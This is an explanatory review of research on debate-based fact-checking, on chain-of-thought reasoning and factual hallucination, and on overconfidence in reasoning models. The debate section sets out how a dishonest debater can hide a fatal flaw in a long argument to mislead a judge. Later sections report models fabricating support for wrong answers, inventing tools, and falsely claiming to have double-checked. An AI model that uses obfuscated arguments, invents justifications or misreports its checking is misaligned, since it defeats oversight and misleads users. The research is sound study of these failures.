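Some systems use opposing arguments to check individual claims. In Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, a model writes arguments for and against a claim, and a judge model rates each argument and compares the opposing ones. In the simplest version, with one argument on each side, let τ be the claim's initial score, s the strength of the supporting argument and a the strength of the attacking one. The final score is

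τ + (s − a)(1 − τ) if s is at least a, and τ − (a − s)τ otherwise

Suppose the claim that the Tolsby bridge opened in 1887 starts with a score of 0.5, and has a supporting argument rated 0.7 and an attacking one rated 0.4. The score becomes 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. The system accepts any claim that scores above 0.5, so it accepts this one.

Wadhwa and colleagues report that this method beat both direct questions and step-by-step reasoning on claims about medicine, general knowledge and common misconceptions. It worked substantially better when a separate 70-billion-parameter model judged. A larger judge probably knows more facts, so that improvement may have little to do with the arguments.

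### When the true side has nothing to show

A rating of 0.7 for the 1887 argument would mean only that the judge found it convincing. The argument may cite a newspaper report that the model invented and the judge can't look up, and the opposing model can invent another. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a version of the story in which that answer is right.

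Debate fails if both models have learned the same error, such as that a bridge opened in 1884 when it actually opened in 1887. An experimenter can assign one model to defend 1887, but it will have no real evidence to offer. If the models choose their own answers, as Irving and colleagues proposed, both will choose 1884 and the judge will see no disagreement. Using two different models reduces this risk only partly, because different models often make the same errors.

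Irving and colleagues suggest that judges should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. This would let debaters abstain, but they did not have that option in any of the experiments above.

A judge also can't rely on how confident the debaters are. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates among ten models and privately asked each debater after every speech how likely it was to win. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones. The two sides' estimates should total 100%, but by the end they totaled about 167% on average.

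Confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. It rose from 50.0% to 57.1% even when the prompt said that the chance of winning was exactly 50%. These debates were about policy, and the models were estimating their chance of winning, not whether a statement was true. The results still suggest that hearing the other side doesn't make a debater notice the weaknesses in its own case.

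### Arguments that hide their flaw

An honest debater may know that the other side is wrong but be unable to show where the error is. Barnes and Christiano found this in 2020 when they had people debate physics questions, as they report in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

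In one example, a liar claims that a very large number, the product of two unknown primes, has no factors below some point and none above it. The opponent can run a quick test that proves the number has factors, but the test doesn't identify them, so the opponent can't say which half of the claim is false. The liar can reply that the opponent's proof must also contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, but they built less obvious versions for every physics question they studied.

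The liar doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. They can just keep adding plausible smaller claims, each with about an even chance of being false if the main answer is wrong. Checking a few steps at random rarely exposes the flaw. If one of 1,000 steps is false, checking 20 finds it only 2% of the time. This matters more for an answer that rests on a long chain of reasoning, such as a proof, than for a date.

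Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a different game, in which the second debater doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. The prover gives an answer and splits the argument for it into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
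4. The prover splits that claim in turn, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns points for correctly saying whether the estimate is too high or too low, and earns more when the error is larger. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 0.9 probability of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimate will be off by at most 0.01, so hiding a flaw earns the prover very few points.

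The proof that honest answers win depends on two main assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε

for some modest number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Reversing that majority would require a quarter of those favourable studies to be wrong, which makes ρ equal to 4. A 1% chance of error in each study then creates at most a 4% chance of reversing the majority. By contrast, a 20-step argument that fails if any step fails has a ρ of 20, and the same 1% chance of error creates up to a 20% chance of failure.

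The estimator can defeat a correct argument if the argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because a false argument still loses on average. Three of the authors later corrected an error in the definition of stability in an early version of their main theorem.

Training might also be difficult in practice. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument is split. With ρ at 4 and three splits, that is 1/256 of a point, which is a weak training signal. The computation the estimator needs also grows about eightfold with each extra claim in a split, so each split must contain few claims. The guarantee is mathematical, and it remains to be seen whether trained language models would play the game this way.

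## Does reasoning step by step reduce factual errors?

Reasoning step by step greatly reduces errors in answers that a model has to work out. It also helps a model recall facts it has stored, but beyond a modest amount, more reasoning mostly changes how often the model answers. When the model lacks the fact, or the question is about something that doesn't exist, reasoning can lead the model to make up more.

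### Why written steps help

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If it answers immediately, all the work has to fit into the computation for the first few tokens. Writing out steps allows more computation and stores intermediate results the model can use later. For example, to multiply 47 by 36, a model can write that 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282. It then only has to add the two numbers to get 1,692.

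*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) popularised the method. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model on GSM8K from about 18% to 57%. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, it did about as well as when it answered directly, so at that time the extra tokens alone were not enough to improve accuracy.

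In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague and colleagues analysed results from more than 100 papers and ran their own tests on 14 models. Nearly all the large gains from step-by-step reasoning were in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, which covers many subjects, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. These experiments mostly prompted ordinary models to reason, so the results may not apply to reasoning models.

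### Deriving an answer and recalling one

The question "What is 47 × 36?" contains everything needed to answer it, but answering "When did the swing bridge open in Tolsby?" requires a fact that isn't in the question. Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested the same reasoning models on both kinds of question in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. To get answers without step-by-step reasoning, they left the model's reasoning section empty.

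| Accuracy (%) | Trivia, direct | Trivia, with reasoning | Mathematics, direct | Mathematics, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2 | 60.1 | 25.9 | 80.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 | 55.1 | 71.6 | 85.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 | 12.7 | 65.5 | 64.9 |

Reasoning raised trivia scores by about 14 points for the two larger models, far more than the 2024 analysis would suggest. Some of that gain may come from weak direct answers, since the developers trained these models to reason first. The uneven results in mathematics probably have a similar cause. Two of the models did well without a reasoning section, perhaps because they wrote the steps in the answer.

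Many questions require both recalling facts and reasoning from them. To say which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died, a model has to recall the year and then match an album to it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested models on a set of such questions called FRAMES, as well as on SimpleQA, which asks for single facts. Turning on a small amount of reasoning raised accuracy on FRAMES for all six models compared. Qwen3-8B went from 8.3% to 17.0% and GPT-5 from 14.6% to 64.9%. GPT-5's gain came partly from answering more often, because without reasoning it had abstained on 75% of the questions.

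On SimpleQA, the same switch had very different effects. Each cell in the table below gives the figure without reasoning, then with it. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's results.

| SimpleQA (%) | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 | 55 → 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 | 85 → 65 |
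| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 | 70 → 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 | 62 → 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 | 95 → 90 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 | 92 → 91 |

Only the two OpenAI models became much more accurate on the questions they answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted more questions, so it got more right and more wrong. Qwen3-8B gave far fewer false answers because it abstained more often, but it recalled nothing new.

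### How reasoning brings back a stored fact

Reasoning helps even with single facts, which is surprising because there is nothing to break into steps. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, suggest that models often store a fact without being able to produce it on demand. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

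The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about 26% to 34% of these facts without reasoning and about 11% to 12% with it. Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but did not know directly, and at most 20% of the facts it had not stored.

Reasoning helped most with rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages, nearly as large a share as from the most popular ones, but without reasoning it could recall only 63.3% of those it had stored. Reasoning raised that figure by 20.1 percentage points, compared with 11.3 points for popular facts.

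These tests probably overstate the gap between storage and recall. A model that answered three of the four questions reliably still counted as not knowing the fact, and the passage used to test storage may have helped it guess. Facts from Wikipedia are also more prominent than many of the facts people ask about. But the sharp difference between stored and unstored facts is still good evidence that reasoning helps with retrieval.

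To test why reasoning improves accuracy, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (*Thinking to Recall*, 2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a corrected version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. Ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9% in another part of the paper, so the filler produced most of the gain on a single attempt.

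A single "Let me think" helped less than repeating the phrase, which suggests that the model uses the extra tokens for computation. Dots did not help in Wei and colleagues' 2022 experiments, perhaps because those models had not been trained to reason before answering. On the SimpleQA questions, adding more than about 2,000 tokens of filler made the results worse.

The content of the reasoning matters too. Gemini answered wrongly when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the earlier kings and then correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues collected the facts from such chains of thought, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. The model answered more questions correctly with these facts than with filler text of similar length. Related facts seem to make the missing one easier to retrieve.

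Step-by-step reasoning works less well when the related facts it includes are false. On SimpleQA questions, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every checkable fact in the chain of thought was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce more false steps and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared chains of thought for the same question, and found a smaller gap.

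In one simulation, choosing only chains of thought whose facts a search engine had confirmed raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 27.9% to 31.3%. But a system that can search for every intermediate fact could also search for the answer.

### Answers that reasoning repairs and spoils

Reasoning can raise average accuracy while still making many right answers wrong. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen3 on trivia questions with reasoning off and on, and counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The first four columns of the table are shares of all questions, and the recovery and harm rates are calculated from them.

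| Qwen3 size | Wrong both ways (%) | Repaired (%) | Spoiled (%) | Right both ways (%) | Recovery rate (%) | Harm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 62.98 | 12.32 | 5.38 | 19.32 | 16 | 22 |
| 4B | 48.06 | 12.15 | 5.83 | 33.96 | 20 | 15 |
| 8B | 36.08 | 11.74 | 7.50 | 44.68 | 25 | 14 |
| 14B | 30.43 | 10.45 | 6.75 | 52.36 | 26 | 11 |
| 32B | 28.60 | 10.22 | 6.27 | 54.92 | 26 | 10 |

With step-by-step reasoning, larger models corrected a larger share of their wrong answers and changed a smaller share of their right answers to wrong ones. Their net gain still fell, from 6.9 points for the smallest model to 4.0 for the largest, because they had fewer wrong answers to correct. If the largest model's rates of both kinds of change stayed the same, reasoning would stop improving accuracy once direct answers were right about 72% of the time.

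In one case, a model correctly answered at first that Australia administers Christmas Island, but when it reasoned, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Random sampling alone would have changed some answers, so reasoning did not cause every change.

### What more effort buys

Developers of reasoning models often let users choose how long a model reasons. Zhao and colleagues compared these settings in 14 models on three sets of factual questions, without search. Accuracy rarely kept rising as models reasoned longer. OpenAI's o4-mini generated more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. Gemini 2.5's accuracy rose at first, mainly because the lowest limit cut its reasoning short.

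More reasoning effort often increased the share of wrong answers. On SimpleQA, going from low to high effort raised that share by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. The share fell by 4.4 points for xAI's Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

Zhao and colleagues followed individual questions to find out whether the errors disappeared because models recalled more or because they abstained. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer at high effort, it abstained in 93.1% of cases and found the right answer in the rest. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the share of abstentions was 88.8%. The increases in errors came from models abstaining less. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors on SimpleQA, 95.0% were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Longer reasoning led the model to answer them, often with made-up support.

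Self-consistency reduced errors more reliably. All five models tested gave fewer wrong answers with 15 samples than with one, again mostly because they abstained more often.

The paper also proves a limit on what reasoning can do without search. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers, and the trained model holds I bits of information about which one is right. However long it reasons,

chance of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

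For a birthday, m is 365 and log₂ m is about 8.5. If the model has no information about the date, the lower bound on its error rate is 1 − 1/8.5, or about 88%. The actual error rate for a random guess is higher, at 364/365. If the model has four bits of information about the date, the bound falls to about 41%.

This is compatible with the evidence on recall. The theorem limits a model to the information it already holds, but a direct answer may use only part of that information. A little reasoning can use more of it, which leaves less for further reasoning to add.

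More reasoning can continue to reduce errors when the model can search for new information. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions about hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy did not change and its wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

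Results in Korean also varied by model. *KoSimpleQA* (2025) compares reasoning versions of several models with their base versions on Korean factual questions. For Qwen3-8B, right answers rose by 2.5 points and wrong ones fell by 4.8. For HCX SEED-14B, a Korean model, abstentions fell by 4.5 points, while right and wrong answers rose by almost equal amounts.

Better reasoning can come with more false answers. In April 2025, OpenAI reported hallucination rates on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, of 16% for o1, its first reasoning model, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI attributed o3's higher rate to its making more claims overall, both true and false. o3 was also more accurate than o1, at 59% compared with 47%. These were different models, so the figures do not isolate the effect of reasoning for longer.

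Four months later, OpenAI reported the opposite result for GPT-5. On typical ChatGPT prompts with web search on, it found factual errors in 11.6% of responses without thinking and 4.8% with thinking. Search may explain part of the difference from the tests above, in which models had to rely on memory.

### Errors about what is in the prompt

A model can also be wrong about information it has been given. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) built small artificial worlds in which software can determine every correct answer. In one, a character moves around a grid with doors, fires and floods. The others use chess positions and records of work on a computer's command line. Perception questions are about what is visible, while causal questions are about what an action or event will lead to, such as which squares will still be passable after a flood spreads.

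| Wrong answers (%) | Opus 4.6, direct | Opus 4.6, thinking | Sonnet 4.6, direct | Sonnet 4.6, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, perception | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Grid, causal | 20.1 | 25.2 | 19.7 | 24.0 |
| Grid, all questions | 5.9 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Chess, all questions | 33.3 | 24.7 | 39.7 | 19.8 |

The rise in causal errors is surprising because answering these questions requires derivation, which reasoning usually helps with. Liu and colleagues suggest that simulating several steps ahead gives a model more chances to invent a state of the world. In chess, however, reasoning slightly reduced Opus's causal errors, from 50% to 48%, and cut its errors in tracking a long game from 29.2% to 2.1%. The grid result may therefore depend on details of that world, such as the notice boards. On one level, Opus made more errors with an accurate notice board than with none.

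GPT-5.5's error rate in chess fell from 48.3% without reasoning to 0.3% with it. Without reasoning, the model had only 256 tokens for its answer, which left little room to work anything out.

In the command-line tests, the hardest questions were those where the right answer was that the record did not contain enough information. Reasoning raised GPT-5.5's overall accuracy from 86.4% to about 95%, but on these questions the model did worse at low, medium and extra-high effort than with no reasoning, and better only at high effort.

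### Things and tools that do not exist

Questions about invented things test this more directly, since any description of them is a hallucination. Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 62,000 plausible names for *PHANTOMBENCH* by recombining real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" from "nuclear chemistry". They kept only names that did not appear in a collection of more than three billion documents.

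| Hallucination rate on invented terms (%) | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4.1 | 54.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 2.4 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.3 | 26.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 |

The reasoning models, in the first three rows, usually recognised that a term did not exist when asked directly, but often supplied a meaning when the question assumed it did. Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary ones. Most of the comparisons here fit that conclusion, but Gemma 3, an ordinary model, did worse than any of the reasoning models. The models also differ in training and size, so the table does not show that reasoning caused the difference.

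The comparison within gpt-oss-20b is better controlled, and more reasoning lowered the rate in that model. But the percentages cover only responses that reached a final answer. At medium effort, the model often ran out of tokens first, and those unfinished responses might have included more inventions.

An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can make a similar mistake by calling a tool that does not exist or one that cannot do the job. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with 296 requests that each needed a particular tool, such as one that gives the current time in a named village. They gave the model either no tool or only an irrelevant one, so the right response was to say that it could not help.

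They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks in two ways that differed only in whether the model had to reason before acting.

| | Hallucination with no tool (%) | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool (%) | Score on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained to act directly | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then act | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

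Training on school arithmetic, which involved no tools, also raised the rates. Yin and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning itself drives the increase. But the table shows that the model that reasoned also learned much more about completing tool-use tasks, so it may have learned more strongly that every request calls for a tool.

Turning reasoning on in an already trained model had a smaller effect. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4% (about four requests) with no tool available, and from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant tool. Telling models not to invent tools helped only slightly. Training them to prefer honest responses helped more but made them worse at their tasks.

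### Rewarding more than the final answer

The usual way of training reasoning models does little to encourage them to answer "I don't know". A common form of reinforcement learning samples several answers to one question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose a model responds to an obscure question eight times. It guesses correctly once by chance, guesses wrong four times, and answers "I don't know" three times. The table compares a reward that only credits right answers with one that also deducts a point for wrong answers.

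| | Reward, right answers only | Compared with average | Reward, with penalty | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1 answer) | 1 | +0.875 | 1 | +1.375 |
| Wrong (4 answers) | 0 | −0.125 | −1 | −0.625 |
| "I don't know" (3 answers) | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.375 |

Under the first rule, training discourages honest abstentions just as much as false answers, and strongly encourages lucky guesses. Under the second, it also encourages abstention. The one-point penalty matches Kalai and colleagues' benchmark rule when the confidence threshold is 50%. A model that Chen, Asai and colleagues trained with a reward for factual correctness also learned to abstain.

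Other changes to the reward improve recall but do little to increase abstention. Ma and Hewitt trained gpt-oss-20b on trivia questions and rewarded only correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new trivia questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on questions people had typed into Google. On SimpleQA it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. The chains of thought did not look clearly better, and sometimes the trained model just reached the right answer sooner. Wrong answers and abstentions both earned nothing, so the reward did not encourage the model to be more cautious.

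Wang and colleagues tried to stop reasoning from spoiling answers that the model already gets right. For each question, their method samples six answers with reasoning and two without, scores each +1 if it is right and −1 otherwise, and compares each score with the average of all eight. This increases the penalty for a wrong reasoned answer when the model can answer correctly without reasoning. For example, if both direct answers are right and half of the reasoned ones are wrong, the average is 0.25, so a wrong reasoned answer falls 1.25 below it. Without the direct answers, the average would be 0 and a wrong answer would fall only 1 below it.

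Across six sets of factual questions, this training method raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 22.8% to 25.5%, compared with 23.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. Qwen3-8B's rose from 27.6% to 29.6%. The method depended on choosing training questions for which reasoning had made a clear difference, since random questions barely helped. It scores an abstention as badly as a false answer, and the results include only accuracy, so they don't show whether the models became more willing to say that they did not know.

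A third approach is to reward the reasoning steps as well as the final answer. Li and Ng (2025) point out in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that a model which always gives the same wrong answer always gets zero reward, so training on final answers alone gives it no signal to change. Their method compares each sentence of the reasoning with supplied evidence. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is right.

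A correct answer gets a reward of 2 if it is reached through four supported sentences, and 0 if all four are contradicted. The method also adjusts the training signal for each sentence, so it can discourage a false statement in an otherwise successful answer. Li and Ng report that Qwen2.5 and Llama models trained this way hallucinated less and did better at mathematics. However, the reward does not explicitly favour declining to answer, and it requires reliable evidence for each training question. Such evidence is hardest to find for the obscure facts that models most often invent.

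## How can reasoning go wrong and still sound certain?

A chain of thought can be logically valid and still end in a false answer if it starts from something the model made up. Writing out the reasoning also tends to raise the probability a model assigns to its answer, even when the answer is wrong. The explanation can then make people more willing to accept a wrong answer.

### A valid argument with an invented premise

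Suppose a model gives this argument about the bridge in Tolsby:

1. The swing bridge opened in the same year as the harbour railway.
2. The harbour railway opened in 1884.
3. So the swing bridge opened in 1884.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The date of the railway is right, but the model invented the first premise. The bridge actually opened in 1887. A reader who checks only whether the conclusion follows will find nothing wrong, because finding the error takes information about the town that the argument doesn't contain.

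A right answer doesn't prove that the premises were true either. If the model had also misdated the railway to 1887, two false premises would have led to the right year.

### How errors add up

If each step in a ten-step chain is right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For 20 steps it is 36%. If each step is right 99% of the time, the chance for ten steps rises to 90%.

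Real steps are not independent, because errors cluster in hard problems. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of its problems and 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 95% per step, but the share of ten-step chains with no error is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 67%. One wrong step can also cause several more, so the chains that do go wrong may contain more errors than they would if steps were independent.

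Models can also correct their errors. If a model makes an error in 5% of its steps but notices and repairs 80% of those errors, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error, and about 90% of ten-step chains end up free of them. Some wrong steps also do no damage, as when PaLM 2 left a word out of a list and later put it back.

*Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) measured how errors accumulate on GSM8K math problems by estimating how much information solutions from three small models carried about the correct solutions. The loss of information could grow much faster than the solution's length. Harder problems usually need longer solutions, though, so difficulty rather than length may explain some of that loss.

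Errors can also become harder to detect as they pass from one agent to the next. *The Hallucination Snowball* tracked 346 planted errors through a system of four agents that wrote financial analyses. A false figure went into a calculation, then into prose, and then into an edited conclusion. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the last.

### Inventing support for a wrong answer

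Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer first and then makes up a reason for it. Zhang, Press and colleagues call this snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2024). When they asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is a prime number, it answered no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685. GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677 when they asked about that separately.

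Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 yes-or-no questions for each of three tasks. In the first, the model had to say whether a number was prime, and every number was. In the second, it had to say whether a given US state had ever had a senator who attended a given college, and none had. In the third, it was given a list of 12 one-way flights and had to say whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. A model that answered wrongly therefore had to support its answer with a false factor, a false claim about a senator or a flight that did not exist. They extracted that claim and asked the same model about it in a new conversation.

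| | GPT-4, wrong answers (%) | False support recognised (%) | Llama 2 70B, wrong answers (%) | False support recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 74.8 | 92.5 | 49.6 | 86.7 |
| Senators | 87.0 | 74.3 | 53.0 | 97.0 |
| Flights | 88.4 | 94.3 | 97.4 | 97.3 |

GPT-3.5 answered 60% of the questions incorrectly on average, and it recognised as false 67% of the incorrect claims it had made to support those answers. The models could reject the same claims when given them separately, so these hallucinations did not come from missing knowledge.

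The error rates exaggerate how bad the models were, because every question in a set had the same right answer. A model that leaned towards "no" would get almost every prime wrong. The recognition figures for primes have a similar weakness, since a model could pass that check by always denying that one number is a factor of another.

Zhang and colleagues attribute snowballing to models answering before they reason. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before working through the question. That word then became part of the text the model used to predict the rest, and the most likely continuation of "No" is a reason for saying no. Sampling at a higher temperature didn't help, because the model still answered first.

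Asking for the reasoning first, with the instruction "Let's think step by step", cut GPT-4's average error rate from 83.4% to 3.9% and GPT-3.5's from 60.1% to 9.4%. Llama 2's hardly changed. The improvement doesn't show how many of the original errors came from committing to an answer before reasoning, because writing out the steps also let the models do more computation before answering.

The instruction stopped working when each question combined three problems, such as three numbers to test. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were wrong on more than half of these questions, and at least 65% of the errors snowballed. The models had gone back to answering each part before working it out.

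### Models that can go back

Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples of backtracking, which ordinary text rarely contains because writers delete their mistakes before publishing. Reasoning models now learn to backtrack during training, and Tsui found that these models had little or no blind spot for errors planted in their own text.

A false statement in the prompt is harder for models to overcome. *PHRBench* (2026) gave 18 models 460 questions about science and programming, each with background information that was either true or contained one planted falsehood. Accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average with the false background. The last column below is calculated from the benchmark's results.

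| | Accuracy with true background (%) | Accuracy with false background (%) | Loss, as a share of initial accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.2 | 44.2 | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0 | 43.8 | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.2 | 47.4 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6 | 44.7 | 27 |

The paper concludes that larger models in several families are more vulnerable to false context. In the Qwen2.5 family, the larger model lost more right answers only because it had more to begin with, but in the Qwen3 family the larger model also lost a larger share of its right answers.

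The benchmark also sorts responses by whether the model accepted the falsehood, worked around it or corrected it. Relatively few responses corrected it and then reached the right answer. In those that did, the model's predictions tended to shift more often from one step to the next, as one would expect if it was revising its conclusions.

Some of the planted falsehoods misstate the conditions of the problem, which a model can reasonably accept from a user, so these failures may not all reflect bad reasoning. GPT-5.2's answers also averaged only 45 tokens, so its large loss is weak evidence about models that reason at length.

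Going back over earlier steps doesn't guarantee a right answer either. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 chains of thought from 15 models. Training models to reason made them correct themselves, test hypotheses and admit uncertainty more often, but these habits weren't the ones most closely associated with right answers. Well-calibrated confidence was one of the best signs of a right answer, while admitting uncertainty was often unrelated or negatively related to being right. Hard questions probably produce both more doubt and more errors, so the negative relationship doesn't mean that doubt causes errors.

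### Three kinds of confidence

Confident wording is a poor guide to accuracy. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) tested models on a simple puzzle about how many sisters Alice's brother has. Cohere's Command R+ model described a wrong solution as "clear and unambiguous", and Claude 3 Opus claimed to have double-checked a wrong solution.

Researchers use more exact measures of certainty. Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. Stated confidence is the number or phrase the model gives when asked how sure it is. Agreement among samples is how often the model reaches the same answer when it answers the question again from scratch.

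After a model reasons step by step, the token probability of its answer can be much higher than the share of repeated attempts that reach the same answer. Suppose a model answers a question about the Tolsby bridge many times, reasoning from the beginning each time, and about 40% of its answers are 1884. In one of those attempts, once the chain of thought has concluded that the bridge and the railway opened together in 1884, the model may give the answer "1884" a token probability of 99%. That probability measures how well the answer fits the reasoning already written, rather than how likely the reasoning is to be right.

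*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found evidence for this explanation in models that answer questions about images. Confidence was higher when the final answer appeared more often in the chain of thought. Confidence was lower when the chain was longer, so length alone did not cause the higher confidence.

### A small calibration table

A model is well calibrated if it is right on about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. In this invented example, a model answers the same 100 questions with and without reasoning:

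| Confidence | Direct answers | Right | Answers with reasoning | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 36 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| 75% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 15 | 9 (60%) |
| 55% | 30 | 15 (50%) | 5 | 2 (40%) |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 100 | 75 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each row. Every gap is 5 points without reasoning and 15 points with it, so the error rises from 0.05 to 0.15.

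Reasoning made this model more accurate, but the number of wrong answers given with 95% confidence rose from four to 16. If a system showed users only answers given with 95% confidence, the share of those answers that were wrong would rise from 10% to 20%.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, used token probabilities to measure the confidence of seven models on MMLU. All seven became more confident when they reasoned before answering, and confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. Calibration error rose in five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, where it went from 0.11 to 0.28. It fell in the two most accurate models, from 0.13 to 0.11 for GPT-4o and from 0.21 to 0.18 for GPT-4o-mini.

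Those two improvements came from higher accuracy. Fu and colleagues also compared calibration only on questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, so that accuracy could not differ. On those questions, reasoning made calibration worse in all seven models.

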